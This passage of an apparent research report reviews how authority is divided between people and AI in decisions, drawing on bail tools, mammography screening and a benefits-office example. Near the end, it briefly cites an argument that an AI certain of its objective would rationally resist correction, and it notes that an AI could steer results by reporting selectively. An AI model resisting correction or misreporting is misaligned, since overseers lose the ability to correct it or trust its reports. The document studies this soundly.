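People can also choose in advance which cases a model may decide. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call this conditional delegation in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. They had 240 online workers act as moderators of a discussion site. The workers searched comments for a keyword, checked how the model had judged the matching comments, and decided whether to trust it on comments containing that word. The model could then report a comment as toxic only if it contained an approved word.

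The workers' rules made the model's reports more precise, even when it had learned from a different kind of comment than those it was judging. The combination beat keyword rules without a model only when the model had learned from similar comments. The experiment measured how many reports were right and how many toxic comments they covered, and it ignored comments outside the rules, as volunteer moderators often do. A benefits office cannot ignore claims, so it would need caseworkers for every claim its rules left out.

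Such a rule could help the cleaner where an error estimate might not. The office could ask on the claim form whether the claimant's employer or hours have changed in the last three months, and let the software decide only if neither has. Her claim would go to a caseworker whatever its score, because the people who wrote the rule knew something about the earnings record that was not built into the model.

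The method depends on people recognising the cases that the machine handles better. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when they cannot. In its model, the person sees some features of a case and the machine sees others. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and the person must keep or hand over the whole category, even if the machine is better at only some of the cases in it. For example, a caseworker who can tell from the form that a claimant is self-employed, but not whether their income is steady, must either decide all self-employed claimants' cases or hand them all to the machine.

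This changes which machine is best. In their worked example there are 16 equally likely cases, and the right answer to each is a number. The person can sort them into four categories of four. In one category the right answer is always 40, so the person is never wrong. In the other three it is 0, 8 or 40, depending on information available only to the machine. A machine designed to do as well as possible on all 16 cases has an average squared error of 202 when it works alone. If the person hands over the three difficult categories and keeps the easy one, the team's average squared error is 54.5.

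That machine's answers are a compromise, because it was also designed for a category it will never receive. A machine designed only for the three difficult categories does worse alone, with an error of about 268, but the team's error falls to about 5.3. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the two designs can be arbitrarily large. An office that buys the model with the best overall accuracy may therefore end up with a less accurate team.

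They also prove that finding the best design is computationally hard in general, although efficient methods exist for several kinds of problem. Repeatedly retraining the machine on the cases people hand over does not always reach the best design, but it often came close in their simulations. The analysis assumes that people know whether they or the machine does better on average in each category, but caseworkers who rarely learn how a claim turned out would know much less.

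### When a person with AI does better than either alone

So far the software and the person have worked separately, but in the benefits office the caseworker sees the software's draft. Whether that helps depends largely on whether the two have different information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's result is unknown, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and they relied on separate evidence, the probability is 83.1%, which might justify treatment when a single flag could not.

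If the person and the machine both relied on the same X-ray, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right. People still tend to treat the machine's advice as independent confirmation, a mistake known as correlation neglect. A caseworker in the benefits office makes this mistake by rereading the cleaner's tax record and treating it as further support for the software's refusal, which was based on the same record.

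Amin and colleagues model a person who makes this mistake while estimating an unknown quantity. They measure the quality of information by its precision, which is higher when the information is less noisy. Let k be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h that of the person's own information and a that of the AI's. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The expected squared errors are:

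| Who decides | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 / (k + h) |
| AI alone | 1 / (k + a) |
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 1 / (k + h + a) + 2λa / (k + h + a)² |

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. Overlap is severe if λ is above ½ + h / 2(k + h). With severe overlap, the AI should decide alone as soon as it is better than the person. With moderate overlap, it should decide alone only once it is better by a margin, because until then a person who sees its advice does better than either alone.

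If k and h both equal 1, severe overlap begins at 75%. The formulas then give these ranges for the AI's precision, where 1 means that it is as good as the person:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | Below 1.71 | Above 1.71 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

At 60% overlap, a weak AI's advice makes the person's decisions worse, so the office would do better to hide it. The case for leaving the decision to the AI alone comes entirely from correlation neglect, the person's failure to allow for the evidence they share with the AI. A person who allowed for it properly would never do worse with the advice than without it, and would always add something to what the AI knows. The range in which a person should stay involved would therefore widen if the office trained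 caseworkers better, gave them a screen that separates new evidence from old, or showed them the payslips, which the software has never seen.

Amin and colleagues do not measure overlap in any real workplace, so their figures illustrate the argument and should not be used to set policy. Experiments broadly support the argument, though. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) reports a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

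### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial tested routing and advice together. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Double reading finds more cancers than a single reading but takes far more work. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which software gave each screening examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 to 10, could also see marks on suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. In retrospective studies of the same version of the software, 87–90% of the cancers detected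 at screening were in examinations with a score of 10. Lång and colleagues do not base the cut-off on the comparison of costs that Chow's rule requires.

The radiologists kept the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests, and they could take difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together. But they were instructed to recall women the software placed in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the software flagged 490 as being in this group. The radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer.

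In those interim results, AI-supported screening required 46,345 readings, against 83,231 for standard screening, a reduction of 44.3%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same reduction, 44.2%, for the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance.

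The trial gives much stronger evidence than simulations can, because it followed real patients long enough for missed cancers to appear. It does not show how much of the gain came from routing and how much from the scores and marks. The designers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, expecting them to look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. They were relying on the reader's error rate changing with the machine's output, but the office's simple calculation treats that rate as fixed. The trial also took place at one reading centre with one AI product, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

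The trial also did not test leaving any mammogram to software alone. Among the first 80,000 women, 30,464 in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, or about one for every 5,000 readings. If software could clear these women unaided, having radiologists read their mammograms would be worthwhile only if finding one of those cancers earlier justified the cost of about 5,000 readings.

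Other trials have divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and detection was no worse. AI alone also met the trial's standard for detection. In a Korean study, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review combines the results but advises against using the combined figure, because the trials addressed different questions.

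A hospital that copied the Swedish procedure would also have to watch for software updates. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software on Norwegian screening data. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. Installing the update would change which women got a second reader, even if the hospital kept its rule of "two readers for a score of 10".

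## How giving a machine authority changes human effort

The rule for routing single cases treats a caseworker's error rate as fixed, but caseworkers choose how carefully to read a file, and that choice depends partly on whether their conclusion will count. If the software will settle the claim anyway, an hour spent on the cleaner's payslips is mostly wasted. An office that gives software more authority may therefore get less effort from its staff, and it has to weigh that loss against whatever the software does better.

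### Initiative and control

Aghion and Tirole built their theory around this trade-off, though the superior in their theory is a person, while in the office it is software. A subordinate looks for worthwhile projects, and the superior can look too. Searching takes effort, and the two only partly agree on which project is best. If the superior keeps the right to decide, the subordinate's search makes a difference only when the superior has found nothing, because an informed superior picks their own favourite. The subordinate therefore searches less when the superior searches more. A superior who permanently gives up formal authority can no longer overrule the subordinate, who then works harder, but the superior has to accept the subordinate's favourite.

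Superiors should therefore hand over decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate, and decisions on which they trust the subordinate's aims. They should keep the decisions they already know a lot about, since the subordinate's effort adds little there. A superior with too many subordinates cannot examine every proposal, which makes a promise not to interfere believable and so encourages subordinates to put in effort. In the theory, an organisation of the best size is therefore always somewhat overloaded. The benefits office gets no such advantage from its overloaded caseworkers, because leaving a scoring model unchecked does not improve its scores.

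### Software in the superior's place

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model by giving the principal an AI that searches without effort. They then ask whether the AI or the human agent should have the final say.

When a claimant's hours have just changed, as the cleaner's had, the office could settle the claim by using last month's wages, by averaging over a longer period, or by paying provisionally and correcting the amount later. One of these options is best for the director, and another suits the caseworker, perhaps because it brings fewer phone calls. At the start nobody knows which option is which, and at least one does so much harm that nobody would want to guess.

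The director first gives authority over the final decision to either the caseworker or the AI. The caseworker then chooses an effort level, e, which is also the probability of finding out what each option is worth. The AI finds this out with probability E, its capability, and everyone knows E. The one without authority reports its findings in a form the other can check, and the one with authority picks an option. If neither learns anything, the claim stays in the queue and nobody gains.

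The director and the caseworker each value their own favourite at 1. The caseworker's favourite is worth α to the director, and the director's favourite is worth β to the caseworker. When α and β are near 1, the two nearly agree. Effort e lowers the caseworker's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit of effort lowers it by more than the last.

| | Caseworker has authority | AI has authority |
|---|---|---|
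| Director's payoff | eα + (1 − e)E | E + (1 − E)eα |
| Caseworker's payoff | e + (1 − e)Eβ − e²/2 | Eβ + (1 − E)e − e²/2 |
| Effort the caseworker chooses | 1 − Eβ | 1 − E |

When the caseworker has authority and learns the options, they pick their own favourite, which gives the director a payoff of α. If they learn nothing, they accept any suggestion the AI has. When the AI has authority, its suggestion takes priority, and the caseworker's favourite goes through only if the AI has found nothing.

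The last row follows from the second. Caseworkers increase their effort until its marginal cost, g′(e), equals its marginal benefit. In the general version, that benefit is (1 − Eβ)b under human authority and (1 − E)b under AI authority, where b is what the caseworker's favourite is worth to them. Here, b = 1 and g′(e) = e.

Caseworkers with authority who learn nothing can still rely on the AI, which is worth Eβ to them on average, so learning the options gains them 1 − Eβ. If the AI decides, what they learn matters only when the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. This is never more than 1 − Eβ, because β is at most 1. Both amounts shrink as E grows, so people work less alongside a better AI whoever decides, and their effort drops more steeply when the AI decides. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

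With α at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the equations give:

| AI capability | Effort if caseworker decides | Effort if AI decides | Director's payoff if caseworker decides | Director's payoff if AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | – | 0.800 | – |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.688 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.781 | 0.800 |
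| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.845 | 0.908 |

The director should leave the decision to the caseworker until the AI's capability reaches two-thirds, or about 0.67, and give it to the AI after that. (The working paper also offers a shortcut formula for this kind of cost, but it appears to turn the ratio of the two efforts upside down, and it would give the AI authority at every level of capability. The figures here come straight from the payoffs.)

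The first row is more surprising. Without any AI the director gets 0.8, so an AI with a capability below 0.75 leaves the director worse off, even though it is free and never gives a wrong answer. When the AI's capability is 0.6 and the caseworker decides, the director loses 0.24 because the caseworker makes less effort, and gains back only 0.18 from the AI's suggestions.

How much this matters depends on how hard caseworkers would work without an AI. In the example, they work at full effort. If effort were twice as burdensome to them, they would choose an effort of 0.5 without an AI, the director would get only 0.4, and an AI of any capability would be an improvement. Authority would still switch at about 0.67, because the switch depends on the ratio of the two efforts and both would halve. Caseworkers who already sign 500 refusals a month without reading them have little effort left to reduce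 on those files.

### Better and worse AI on purpose

A principal in this model has to decide who should have authority and also whether a better AI would help. Athey and colleagues combine the two questions into four types of AI:

| Type | Who decides | When it suits | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The AI is close to perfect and unbiased | Keep improving it until it needs no human |
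| Augmentation | Person | The AI is weak, and staff share the principal's aims and work about as hard whatever the AI does | Improve the AI and leave staff in charge |
| Unreliable | AI | The AI is fairly strong, and staff have different aims and slacken sharply as it improves | Keep the AI less reliable than it could be, so that staff stay alert |
| Antagonistic | Person | The AI is weak, and staff share the principal's aims but slacken sharply as it improves | Bias the AI towards results that staff dislike, so that they work to avoid them |

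Whether a system replaces or augments human decision-makers also affects what data the organisation should train it on. A replacement may need data from repeated experiments, while records of past human decisions can be enough for an augmenting system.

The last two types sound perverse, and the worked example gives them little support. The unreliable type never arises in the example, because once capability passes 0.67, every improvement in the AI helps the director. The conditions for that type also partly conflict. The AI gets authority when staff have aims that differ from the director's, but then their effort is worth less to the director, which weakens the reason for holding the AI back.

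An antagonistic AI helps a little, but less than switching the AI off. Suppose the AI's capability is 0.6 and the office alters half of its suggestions so that they are worth 0.8 to the director and nothing to the caseworker. Effort rises from 0.70 to 0.85, and the director's payoff rises from 0.740 to 0.761. Switching the AI off would raise the payoff to 0.8. The office would also find it hard to justify deliberately giving its caseworkers bad suggestions about other people's rent money.

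### Does effort really fall?

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software job that needed mathematical ability. The recruiters were randomly assigned an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each one had a correct answer. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

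Recruiters with a higher-quality AI spent less time on each application, made less effort to uncover information, and were less accurate than those with a lower-quality AI. The result came mainly from experienced recruiters. They thought for themselves when using the weaker AI and improved on its advice, but the same habit hurt their performance when the AI was perfect.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar drop in effort but drew a different lesson from it. They paid 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each as true or false, and showed them an AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it rated at 50%. Some of the gap could be because the AI was certain about statements that anyone would find easy, although people's unaided judgements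 correlated only weakly with the AI's.

Even so, showing people the estimates improved accuracy by more than the lost effort reduced it. People who saw them were right 73.5% of the time, against a predicted 67.3% for people who did not, and a second experiment confirmed the benefit. This goes against deliberately keeping staff less well informed, which both the 2020 model and Dell'Acqua's results seem to favour. A bigger problem than the lost effort was that people trusted their own judgement too much and often overrode the AI when it was confident and right. The best arrangement let the AI decide alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and gave people the remaining cases along with the estimates.

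The two experiments may disagree because they varied different things. A recruiter who knows only that the AI is right 85% of the time has a reason to relax on every application, including those it gets wrong. A fact-checker who sees how certain the AI is about each statement can relax on the more certain ones and focus on the rest. If that is the explanation, the benefits office could limit the damage by showing caseworkers how certain the software is about each claim, provided the figures are calibrated.

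Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 with GPT-4o. In August 2026 they estimated how the results would change with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On this task at least, the newer model can nearly replace people. The best arrangement would still send them some statements, though far fewer, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

Neither experiment changed who had the final say while keeping the AI the same, so they test the effect of a better machine but not of putting a machine in charge. The closest evidence on authority itself involves human managers. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) cites three laboratory studies, based on Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a manager who keeps authority weakens the worker's incentive to find things out. A caseworker might react differently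 to a machine that overrules them, perhaps with more resentment or with less.

### If the assumptions fail

The model's AI always suggests what is best for the director, but an AI bought from a vendor may not. Park found that the training a vendor gives a language model changes how much weight its recommendations put on different groups, such as customers or employees, so an organisation can take on priorities it never chose. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) considers an AI that pursues a stand-in for its principal's aim. It draws on a 2017 model of an AI with an off switch to argue that an AI sure of its objective will rationally resist correction.

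Suppose the AI's suggestions are worth only 0.8 to the director, the same as the caseworker's favourite, and still 0.5 to the caseworker. The caseworker's effort under each arrangement stays the same, because it depends on how often the AI has an answer and what that answer is worth to the caseworker. But at a capability of 0.9, the director's payoff is now 0.764 if the caseworker decides and 0.728 if the AI does. The caseworker should decide at every capability below 1, because the two sources of suggestions are equally good and the caseworker looks harder when in charge. The conclusion that a capable enough AI should have authority therefore no longer holds.

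Everyone in the model also knows how capable the AI is, whereas real caseworkers respond to how capable they believe it is. Suppose the AI decides and its true capability is 0.6. If caseworkers believe it is 0.9, their effort falls to 0.1 and the director gets 0.632 instead of 0.728. If they believe it is 0.3, they work at 0.7 and the director gets 0.824, which is more than without any AI. Dell'Acqua proves a similar result, that distrust of an algorithm makes joint decisions more accurate, but only by assuming that people who make the effort always get the right answer. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues were overconfident, which suggests that people who make the effort are often wrong.

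The director may not know the capability either. That matters less near the switching point, where the loss from giving authority to the wrong party is about 0.01. Dixon proposes revising the AI's share of authority as evidence about its reliability comes in, and giving more weight to its record than to its stated confidence. In simulations, this did better than simpler rules when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a rule that fell back towards the validated process did better when the AI was persistently poor. The simulations don't include caseworkers who put in less effort as the AI's share rises, so they probably make greater delegation look better than it would be in an office.

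Finally, the model covers a single decision, while the office makes 10,000 a month, which gives the director options that the model rules out. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior who deals with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. Staff couldn't rely on that restraint in a one-off decision, because an informed superior would always step in. The director could also let staff act without approval but make their decisions hard to reverse, so that the director reverses them only when a lot is at stake. Either way, the director can keep formal authority and still get much of the effort that giving it up would bring. Software could make the restraint more credible, because the office can set it not to overrule caseworkers on small claims and they can see that it never does.

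Lost effort also does more harm than the model predicts when people make the same kind of decision repeatedly. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the weaker AI got better at working with it over time. Caseworkers who stop opening files may lose the skill they will need when the software has no answer.

### Asking for advice instead

The director could also keep the decision and ask the caseworkers what they know. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares the two approaches when the subordinate is already better informed, so effort is not a factor. The principal does better by handing over the decision unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto is also usually worse for the principal than handing over the decision fully, unless the conflict is extreme.

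Letting people decide can give better results than asking for their advice, because people slant their advice. Suppose caseworkers think awards should be €20 a month higher than the director does. If they decide, every award is €20 too high by the director's standard. If they only advise, they have a reason to exaggerate and the director has a reason to discount what they say, until the advice conveys little more than "low" or "high". The resulting awards could easily be wrong by more than €20.

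Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that the result can fail when the size of the conflict depends on something only the subordinate knows. They tested such a case in the laboratory. In three of four situations, manager and worker wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests matched and misled the manager mainly when interests clashed, so their advice was more useful than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Managers often kept the decision, and whether they delegated had no clear relationship to how closely interests matched.

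Managers who delegated could remove some of the projects from the worker's choice, and they removed more as interests diverged. Given the experiment's payoffs, a manager would do best to leave all three projects open if interests clash less than 30% of the time, exclude the most damaging one if they clash between 30% and about 48% of the time, and dictate the project if they clash more often than that. The benefits office could restrict its software in the same way, for example by letting it award claims or refer them to a caseworker but never refuse them.

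### Who writes the list of options

A principal can keep control after delegating by restricting the options. When software writes the list and a person chooses from it, control shifts to the software, so managers can keep the sign-off and still lose real authority. As Park points out, a prediction, such as the cleaner's score of 74, is only one input among others. A language model's recommendation, by contrast, is a proposed action with reasons attached. Often the same system has already sorted the incoming cases, generated the alternatives and summarised the file, leaving a busy manager little to do except agree.

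An AI with no right to decide could still steer the result by reporting only some of what it found. The effort model leaves this out, because its AI always reports the director's favourite when it finds it.

*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines when a model has binding control over a schedule, such as which machine in a factory does which job. The model has binding control if it fixes or removes choices and no later step can restore them. A model that drops some options therefore has binding control even if an optimiser makes the final choice, but a model that only tells the optimiser which options to try first does not, provided the optimiser can still reach them all. Liu and colleagues also argue that better performance alone does not justify giving a model more authority to release decisions.

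The test needs adjusting for people, because an optimiser may work through every option on a long list, while a caseworker with 40 minutes may stop at the third. The order of the list can therefore matter almost as much to the caseworker as its contents.

Suppose the cleaner's caseworker sees two buttons, one to refuse the claim and one to pay an award based on average earnings over three months. Using last month's wages would be fairest to the cleaner and is what the director would want, but it isn't one of the options. The caseworker has the formal right to decide and could reject both options, but that would leave the claim unsettled. A third button marked "other" would pass Liu and colleagues' test. The caseworker would still have to work out what to enter, and has less reason to make that effort if the software's suggestions are usually good enough.

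## What people do with the power to overrule

A caseworker who is free to choose any outcome, including one the software didn't list, can still review badly. The caseworker may accept a wrong output, reject a right one, or lack the time, information or standing to object. Many wrong acceptances result from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and disregard correct information that contradicts it. People who have seen a machine make mistakes may instead reject its good advice.

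### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers replace with a different decision, is the easiest thing to count. Suppose two teams in the benefits office each read 1,000 draft refusals, 200 of them wrong, and each team overrules 100. Both teams have an override rate of 10%.

| | Team A signs | Team A overrules | Team B signs | Team B overrules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
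| Software wrong (200 drafts) | 110 | 90 | 180 | 20 |
| Software right (800 drafts) | 790 | 10 | 720 | 80 |

Both teams overruled 10% of the drafts, but Team A left 120 wrong decisions (110 missed errors and 10 new ones) and Team B left 260 (180 missed and 80 new). Team B would have done better to sign every draft unread, which would have left 200. It overruled 10% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones, which is what picking 100 files at random would have done on average.

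The office therefore needs to know what share of the wrong drafts its caseworkers overrule, and what share of the right ones. These rates still do not show whether caseworkers were able to object, because a wrong refusal that a caseworker signs counts the same whether the caseworker misread the payslips, never received them, had no time to open the file, or feared trouble from a manager.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight that help separate these causes. Reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. To find out which condition is missing, the office would have to record how long each file was open, which documents the caseworker saw, and what happened to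 people who objected.

Filling in the table also requires knowing which drafts were right, including those nobody challenged. This is especially hard in courts, because when a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and the main studies of judges work around it in different ways.

### Two trials of bail decisions

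The Public Safety Assessment is a scoring tool that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges deciding bail. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and could release the defendant on a signature alone or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial.

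The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and in 75.5% when the judge had. The judge would have made most of the matching decisions without the tool, so the 75.5% is not a measure of how often the tool decided the case.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then offended or missed court, or required cash bail from someone who would have done neither if released. Nobody can count the unnecessary bail decisions directly. But because scores were randomly assigned to cases, the groups with and without scores should contain the same share of people who would neither offend nor miss court if released. If the judge releases a smaller share of those people in one group, the difference must be extra unnecessary bail. The method therefore gives the difference in errors between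 the groups, but not the total in either.

That difference was not statistically significant for any of the three outcomes, so the tool did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. Following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. These are interim results, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that one judge handled all the cases. Another judge might have used the same scores better or worse.

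A later trial in Utah covered 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these judges were harsher than the tool. Cases in which the tool recommended release but the judge required cash bail made up 52.7% of all cases when judges could not see the recommendation, and 46.1% when they could. Agreement with the tool rose from about 42% to 48%, about the same increase as in Wisconsin. But when they departed from the tool, the Wisconsin judge was mostly more lenient and the Utah judges were mostly stricter, so an override rate does not show whether reviewers are harsher or more lenient than the tool.

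Imai and colleagues also question what counts as a correct output. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that. If bail would not make a defendant less likely to reoffend, a judge might reasonably overrule an accurate prediction of high risk. In their analysis, the value of the judges' decisions, with or without the tool, varied substantially with how harmful the analyst considered cash bail itself and imposing it needlessly.

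### Overrides with a different aim

Judges in Virginia could depart from a recommendation based on a risk score, but it still affected their sentences. From July 2002, the state's courts scored people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences who would normally go to jail or prison. If the score was low enough, a box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the cut-off, who should otherwise have been alike. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

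The scores clearly influenced judges, but judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change. Overall imprisonment of eligible offenders did not fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending did. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. Over time they appeared to use the scores less, which Stevenson and Doleac took as a sign that judges did not find them useful. Their 2024 published version also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

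Many of the overrides favoured young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while having been incarcerated five or more times added only nine. Courts have traditionally been more lenient with young offenders because they consider them less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. Many of these overrides were mistaken as predictions of reoffending, though they may have been right as sentencing decisions.

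Other departures are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool.

### Do judges' overrides improve on the algorithm?

Bail decisions in one large mid-Atlantic city allow a cleaner comparison, because the law there lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

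A judge may overrule an algorithm simply because they want to release fewer people, which reflects preference rather than skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been rearrested. Some of those people were in jail, so the researchers couldn't observe what they would have done if released. But the court's shift system assigned judges more or less at random, so the outcomes of people released by lenient judges helped show how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers then fitted a line to extend the pattern to a judge who released everyone.

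On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random, like Team B's. The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so their override rates would not have shown which judges were better.

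The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too little weight to warnings from court staff about specific dangers and too much to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems.

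Angelova and colleagues can estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify which ones do. This makes it hard to let only the best judges overrule the algorithm. The benefits office would have the same problem if it tried to rank ten caseworkers by a few dozen overrides each.

### Too much trust or too little

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk tools in criminal courts and conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They find no sign that judges use the tools as a substitute for thinking, citing the frequent overrides and the declining influence of the scores in Virginia.

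Research on automation bias, much of it from aviation, suggests that people can rely too heavily on automated systems. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would not have shut down an engine in response to such an alert. In a 2005 study, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When it failed, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they worked without it.

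These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measure different things. In the aviation experiments, researchers planted an error and recorded whether people caught it. Most of the court studies measure how often judges depart from a recommendation, or whether their decisions improve overall. A judge who rejects half of a tool's recommendations could still accept most of the wrong ones.

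The settings differ too. Pilots and controllers use equipment that rarely fails, so trusting it is usually sensible. Pretrial risk tools are much less accurate, and judges have other evidence, long experience and a professional duty to decide for themselves. A caseworker who gets a complete draft letter and has a queue to clear may be closer to the pilot's position than the judge's.

Recommendations also influence judges. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. The overall effect could still be modest, since a recommendation matters most when a judge is undecided. A lenient recommendation may also protect judges from blame, because they can point to a low score if a release goes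 wrong. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He also argues that requiring it makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and shifts blame to front-line staff. He would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

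Judges often overrule their tools, but those overrides can be bad ones, so this finding does not refute Green. The mid-Atlantic study supports the concern that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm. The Wisconsin trial complicates it, because the judge there made better decisions than the tool and kept that advantage after seeing its advice. An agency would need to test its own staff with its own software, which is close to what Green proposes.

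### What short experiments miss

Laboratory research does not settle the question for other kinds of work. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while people creating content with AI tended to gain. The meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because most of the AI it tested, in experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, is far weaker than today's.

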